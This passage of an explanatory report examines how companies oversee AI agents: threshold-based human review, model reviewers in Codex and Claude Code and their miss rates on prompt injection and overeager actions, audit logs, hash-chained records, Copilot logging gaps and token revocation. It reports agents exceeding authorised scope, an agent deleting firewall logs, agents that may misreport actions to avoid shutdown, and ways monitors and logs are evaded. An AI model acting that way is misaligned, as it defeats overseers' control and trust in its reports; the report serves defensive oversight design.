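Suppose the invoice assistant makes 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful. An accounts employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each one and catches 80% of the harmful ones. This review takes 100 minutes a day. On average, one harmful request gets through every five working days, or 50 in a year of 250 working days.

Suppose a threshold sends only ten requests a day to the employee and lets the other 190 through. If the threshold selects a harmful request with probability *s*, and the employee catches a selected harmful request with probability *r*, the company stops a share *s* × *r* of harmful requests.

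| What the employee reviews | Harmful requests selected (*s*) | Selected ones caught (*r*) | Time per day | Harmful requests let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 80% | 100 minutes | 50 |
| Ten, with a perfect threshold | 100% | 80% | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Ten, with a good threshold | 90% | 80% | 5 minutes | 70 |
| Ten, with five minutes for each | 90% | 95% | 50 minutes | 36 |
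| Ten, chosen at random | 5% | 80% | 5 minutes | 240 |

If the employee is no more accurate than before, the threshold has to select every harmful request to match full review. If the extra time raises the employee's accuracy to 95%, the threshold has to select at least 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, of them. Five minutes is enough to phone a supplier, so an improvement is plausible. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues generally for treating attention as a limited budget, because a tired reviewer may approve the one request that matters. But the company has to use the time it saves for more careful checks, since having fewer decisions to make did not by itself make Yan's participants stricter.

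The threshold is also the only check on the 190 requests that nobody reads. If it depends only on the amount, an attacker can stay just below it, and *s* falls to almost zero. It should depend on facts that ordinary code can check, such as whether the account number matches the supplier's record.

The assumed 80% catch rate may be too high. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, full review would still take 100 minutes a day but would let through 216 harmful requests a year. An accounts employee who knows the suppliers would probably do better, and the manufacturer could test this by planting a few false requests.

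### Can another model do the reviewing?

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model review an agent's requests in place of the user. OpenAI's documentation for this feature in its coding agent Codex, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex works in a sandbox, and the reviewing model decides only on requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the reviewer received 720 and refused seven. Its 99% approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate.

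Claude Code has a similar reviewer, called auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many customers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version and reports a test of it on "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user authorised while trying to help.

| Reviewer | What it had to stop | Share it let through | Reported by |
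|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Invented overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Invented prompt injection cases | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
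| Claude Code | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | Anthropic |

The earlier version of Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

Independent results are much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to delete old files that didn't specify whose files. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Using stronger models didn't reliably help.

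The reviewers often couldn't have known the right answer, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor earlier tool results. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, the reviewers let through only 8% to 26% of those actions, down from 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test. They also blocked legitimate work less often. With the same sentence in the request from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Stating the limits before work begins therefore helps more than using a better reviewer. A human approver has an advantage here, since the person who made the request usually knows whose files they meant.

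Some mistakes remained even when the rules were clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the possible damage seemed small.

The main objection to automated reviewers is that they may share the weaknesses of the model they check. Suppose an injection fools the agent 1% of the time and the reviewer lets through 5% of harmful actions. If the two failures are independent, 0.05% of attacks succeed. If the same text fools both models, the rate could stay close to 1%.

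Anthropic tries to keep the failures separate by giving its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The reviewer doesn't receive emails, web pages or the agent's explanations, so they can't influence it directly, but it also can't check where a value in a tool call came from. In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

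Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test both products against prompt injection. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with the reviewer off, so the test is almost no use for measuring how much the reviewer adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. That reduction of about 70%, some of which may be due to the sandbox, is well short of the 99.3% that Codex's reviewer caught in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

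Trębacz and colleagues accept that Auto-review can't guarantee security, and OpenAI's guide for companies says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. In the invoice assistant, a reviewing model could safely refuse a payment or send it to an employee, but it shouldn't be able to approve one that the account-number check has refused. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its human reviewers did poorly, missing a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The recommendation is consistent with that result because a person with only a few serious decisions, and time to investigate each, has a much better chance of noticing a dangerous one.

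## Can an audit log show what an agent did and on whose authority?

When an approver misses a harmful request, the company relies on its audit log to find out what the agent did, what triggered it, and whether it is still happening. But having a log isn't enough. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the log entries looked legitimate because the attacker's payments were made under a trusted agent's name.

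### What a useful record contains

OpenAI says a company should record, at a minimum, who started the work, which agent did it and for which task, the tool call and its destination, any approval or policy decision, the result, and the relevant context with sensitive content reduced.

Suppose the accounts clerk asks the invoice assistant to deal with a £400 invoice, and the manufacturer's policy allows the draft. The table compares the log entry when the assistant has its own identity with the entry when it borrows the clerk's.

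| Field | Assistant's own identity | Clerk's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:10 | 14:03:10 |
| Started by | Accounts clerk, at 14:02 | Missing |
| Acted | Invoice assistant, version 3.2 | Accounts clerk |
| Task | Invoice 2207 on order 4471 | Missing |
| Material read | One outside email (by message number), order 4471, supplier record 118 | Missing |
| Call and destination | Create a draft in the payment system | Create a draft in the payment system |
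| Arguments | £400 to supplier 118, account on file, reference 4471 | £400, payee, account number, reference 4471 |
| Decision | Allowed by rule 2, policy version 12 | Missing |
| Approval | None needed for a draft | Missing |
| Credential | Token 9031, expires 14:08 | Clerk's session |
| Result | Draft 8812 created, total for the order now £1,000 | Draft 8812 created |

If the draft turns out to be fraudulent, the poorer record leaves the investigator with these questions:

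- Did the clerk create the draft, or did the assistant?
- Did the clerk ask for this payment, or did something in an email lead to it?
- What had the assistant read beforehand?
- Did anything compare the account number with the supplier's record?
- Which other actions belonged to the same task?
- Can the company cut off the assistant without locking out the clerk?

The poorer record is also unfair to the clerk, who would have to prove that somebody else created the draft.

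The fuller record shows that an outside email was in the prompt when the assistant requested the draft, but even this record doesn't prove that the email influenced the request. It does let the investigator read one email instead of a whole day's.

The log should also include refused calls. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish attempts that a control blocked from harmful actions that went through. If a forged email leads the assistant to request a draft with a new account number and a control blocks the request, the record should end with the refusal and the words "no change". The entry for the result should come from the payment system, since the harness can record only the request it sent and the reply it received.

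Audit logs get harder to follow when several agents share a job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a wrong payment caused by a chain of decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent has a narrow role and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which agent or design choice was at fault. The agencies recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents.

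### Gateway, device and harness

No single component can record a whole job. OpenAI recommends combining evidence from three places.

| Source | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through it, the authority behind them and its decisions | Calls that go round it, and what the model had read |
| Device | Programs, file changes and network connections on that machine | Work on a provider's servers, and usually the purpose of a program |
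| Harness | The request, the contents of the prompt, tool calls and replies | What a tool does after accepting a call; its records are also unreliable if someone has tampered with it |

Someone has to join these records, and timestamps alone may not be enough to match them. If the assistant creates 200 drafts in an hour, it creates one every 18 seconds on average. If two systems' clocks differ by a minute, their records of those drafts can't be matched by time, so every record of a given task needs the same task number.

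Coverage also depends on the product. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes which agents Defender, Microsoft's main security-monitoring service, covers. These are agents that a company builds with Microsoft's tools, agents from other makers that use Microsoft's software kit, and some agents on employees' own machines. Defender does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot's activity goes to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, and a company can forward it to Sentinel, where security teams search their logs. A team that watched only Defender's agent data would therefore miss activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which EchoLeak and ReLeak attacked.

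On devices, Defender's sensor supports four agents, all for software developers: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and app. It collects data through interfaces that each agent's maker provides. A separate setting inspects network requests from agents without such an interface. In November 2026 the feature was available only in a beta version of Defender, and Scalzi advises trying it on a few machines first. An employee who installs some other agent may leave much less evidence.

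### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

OpenAI says harness records can help explain why an agent did something. But the model wrote part of that explanation, and an investigator should treat that part as a lead to check.

A model has no stored record of why it made a call. If asked later, it generates a plausible answer from the text in its context. A malicious email that is still in that context can influence the explanation as well as the original action. Reasoning that the model wrote before the call is more useful because it can reveal a plan, but it is still model output and may leave things out.

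The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or restricted. They recommend comparing what agents report with system logs, using several independent monitors, and flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. For example, the invoice assistant might write that it confirmed a new account number with the supplier. The assistant cannot phone or email anyone, and the gateway's records contain no such call, so the statement is false whatever the reason for it.

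Running the task again won't show whether the first run was harmless. The agencies point out that an agent can act differently on the same prompt, partly because models choose some of their output at random.

### Protecting the log from changes

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent. The agencies' patching agent deleted firewall logs because its permissions allowed it to. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. The harness can send each log entry to a separate program that can add records but can't change old ones.

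A company can also make changes detectable by chaining the records. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. If *r*ₖ is the *k*th record and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, the log stores

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₖ).

Each fingerprint depends on all the records before it. If someone alters the third of 1,000 records, the stored fingerprints no longer match from the third onwards. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate all 998, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The company can also use that copy to check whether anyone has deleted records from the end.

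Chaining protects log entries only after the software writes them. A false entry from a compromised harness would still have a valid fingerprint, and the fingerprints would also be valid if the software never recorded an action.

### The Copilot logging fault

Microsoft's audit log should contain an entry whenever Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a file for an employee. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, happened to notice that some entries were missing while he was testing a new product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the expected entry. This could happen by chance, or a user could cause it with a simple request.

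Korman describes a failure of the audit log. Nothing in the account suggests that the access limits also failed and let Copilot open files its user wasn't allowed to read. An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files, and a later search of the log might have found no record of it.

Korman told Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" in Petri's headline.

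Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers about the flaw. Microsoft's side is known mainly from Korman's account of their messages and a call. Microsoft first said that it gives a flaw a CVE number when customers must act to stay protected. This fix reached them automatically. Korman replied that this wasn't Microsoft's published policy, and Microsoft then said the flaw wasn't serious enough for a number. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. heise's *AI assistant* notes that Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to number critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act.

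Korman concedes that the "important" rating put the flaw below Microsoft's threshold for a CVE number, though he thinks the threshold is wrong. He has the better argument on notifying customers, because the fix couldn't restore entries that Copilot had never written. A company that had closed an investigation because it found nothing in the log now had a reason to reopen it, but could act on that only if it knew about the fault. Some companies also rely on this log to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health data.

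Michael Bargury of Zenity had already described the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise, so the gap was open for at least a year. Pistachio says that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. It infers this from how easily the fault occurred, not from a count of missing entries.

### Later gaps

Twelve days after that fix, Datadog's researchers found another gap, in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change left no entry in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation said they would: changing how users sign in to an agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it, and publishing a new version. Someone allowed to edit an agent could therefore have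 opened it to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Datadog reports the gap |
| 23 September 2025 | Microsoft rates it "important" |
| 5 October 2025 | Microsoft has fixed logging for all four changes |
| 13 November 2025 | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
| 16 January 2026 | One of the two appears some of the time |
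| 2 March 2026 | Microsoft says its engineers can't reproduce the problem |

The two unreliable entries, for sign-in and conversation logging, are the ones an investigator would most want. Datadog Security Labs found the gap by making each documented change on a test agent, waiting 24 hours for entries to arrive, and comparing the log with the documentation. Any company can run the same test, and should repeat it regularly because two entries disappeared again within weeks of the fix.

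Some gaps are part of a product's design. MintMCP, which sells a competing way to log agents, reported that Anthropic had left Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, out of all its audit systems and advised against using it for regulated work. Anthropic has since closed most of that gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that large customers can now retrieve the prompts, responses and tool calls from both products, along with a verified user identity. The coverage is still in beta and excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so a company may have records for only some of its use of the same agent.

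### How much to keep, and for how long

Logging full prompts makes an investigation much easier, but the prompts also contain whatever employees and outsiders typed, such as salaries, medical details and customers' complaints. OpenAI warns that keeping this material can create privacy obligations and cause leaks. A complete log of an agent's prompts could be as attractive to a thief as the database of McKinsey's Lilli, which held tens of millions of chat messages when CodeWall's agent got in.

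OpenAI recommends logging references and details of decisions, and limiting the content itself. For the invoice assistant, the log could hold the email's message number and fingerprint instead of its text. An investigator could then find the email in the mailbox and check whether anyone had changed it, but couldn't recover a deleted email from the log. A reasonable compromise is to store the text of the few prompts that led to a refusal or an escalation, and only references for the rest.

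Providers already separate activity from content. The audit logs that a company can export from Anthropic identify chats and projects by number and leave out their titles and contents, which the account's main owner can export separately. In Microsoft's Purview, an activity record can list the user, time, application and files but contain no prompt. One setting determines whether Purview keeps the text of prompts, and a separate permission determines who may read it (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*). Defender's collection of prompt excerpts is also optional. Leaving out content is good for privacy, but a security team might discover only after an incident that nobody had turned collection on.

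How long records need to be kept depends on how long problems take to be discovered. Microsoft keeps the Payables Agent's prompts and outputs for 20 days. A supplier with 30-day payment terms might not complain about a missing payment until after the prompt that redirected it has been deleted.

Companies need to decide separately how long to keep an agent's memory, because text planted there can influence the agent's work long after the original chat. Redmond (2026) reports in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* that Microsoft is separating the retention rules for Copilot chats from those for Teams and adding support for Copilot's memory.

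### Can anyone spot misuse in the log?

Ordinary rules can easily catch some misuse. For example, an alert can fire when a payment draft contains an account number that isn't in the supplier's record, or when someone turns off an agent's conversation log. Other tools learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. This should work quite well for the invoice assistant, which does one job with four systems, and much less well for a general copilot, whose users make widely varying requests.

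The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that tools tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker impersonating an agent until something confirms a problem.

Log entries can also arrive too late to help stop a theft, though they can still support an investigation. Datadog's researchers allowed a full day for entries to reach Microsoft's log, while the thief who took Cloudflare's support cases copied them in just over three minutes. To interrupt a theft, a control has to inspect the call before it runs. Defender can do this for Copilot Studio agents, but its default rules only record suspicious calls. Scalzi recommends adding a rule that blocks them.

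Scalzi's guide explains which agents Defender can monitor but doesn't say what share of misuse it catches. The catch rates for the automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code don't measure this either, because those tools check one proposed call at a time and don't search a log for a pattern.

A company can measure its detection rate by planting harmless imitations of misuse and counting how many the security team finds. It needs a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If the team finds 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%.

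### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Once a team spots misuse, it has to stop the agent's task and revoke the agent's tokens, because a token can remain valid after its task ends.

Suppose the invoice assistant's payment token lasts an hour instead of five minutes. The authorisation server issues it at 14:03, and a compromised connector copies it. At 14:10 the security team notices strange drafts and shuts the assistant down. The stolen copy still works until 15:03, so the attacker has another 53 minutes to create drafts. A five-minute token would have expired at 14:08, before anyone noticed.

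Revoking the token without stopping the work can also fail. If the assistant has already sent the payment system a batch of 50 drafts, the system may have checked the token when the batch arrived and may keep creating them.

| Response | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | New requests from the model | Use of tokens already issued, including stolen copies |
| Stop issuing tokens | New and replacement tokens | Existing tokens, until they expire |
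| Revoke existing tokens | New calls to services that check for revocation | Calls to services that don't, and work already accepted |
| Cancel accepted work | Drafts still in the queue | Nothing in the queue, but payments already made and data already sent are gone |

Many services don't check on every call whether a token has been revoked. A signed token carries its own expiry time and permissions, so a service can verify it quickly without contacting the server that issued it. But the service can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless it receives notice of the revocation. OpenAI therefore says a suspension should stop new tokens from being issued, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to the services the agent uses.

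It also recommends revoking only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem, so that other work can continue, and then checking that the affected work has stopped. The manufacturer could do this by searching the payment system's log for uses of token 9031 after the revocation. Refused attempts would confirm that the revocation had taken effect, and a successful one would mean that it hadn't.

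OpenAI would let software carry out only containment steps the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear cases to people. It recommends rehearsing the response to a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. Responders should also copy the evidence before rebuilding anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service before the Hugging Face break-in, it erased the messages its agents had left there.

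### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while an ordinary invoice assistant probably wouldn't.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits its purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company using the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have a matching duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

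None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a law postponing them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

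The July law did not change the three logging articles, but it lets the Commission limit some duties for AI in regulated products where other EU product rules give equal protection. Systems already in use before the start date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installs a recruitment agent in 2027 and hardly changes it might therefore never have to meet these logging rules.

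The words "under their control" matter for agents that a provider runs, because the provider may hold the records of prompts and tool calls. Even if a company can export these logs, they may not go back far enough. Anthropic's export covers the past 180 days, slightly less than six months, so a company that needed six months of records would have to download them regularly and store them itself.
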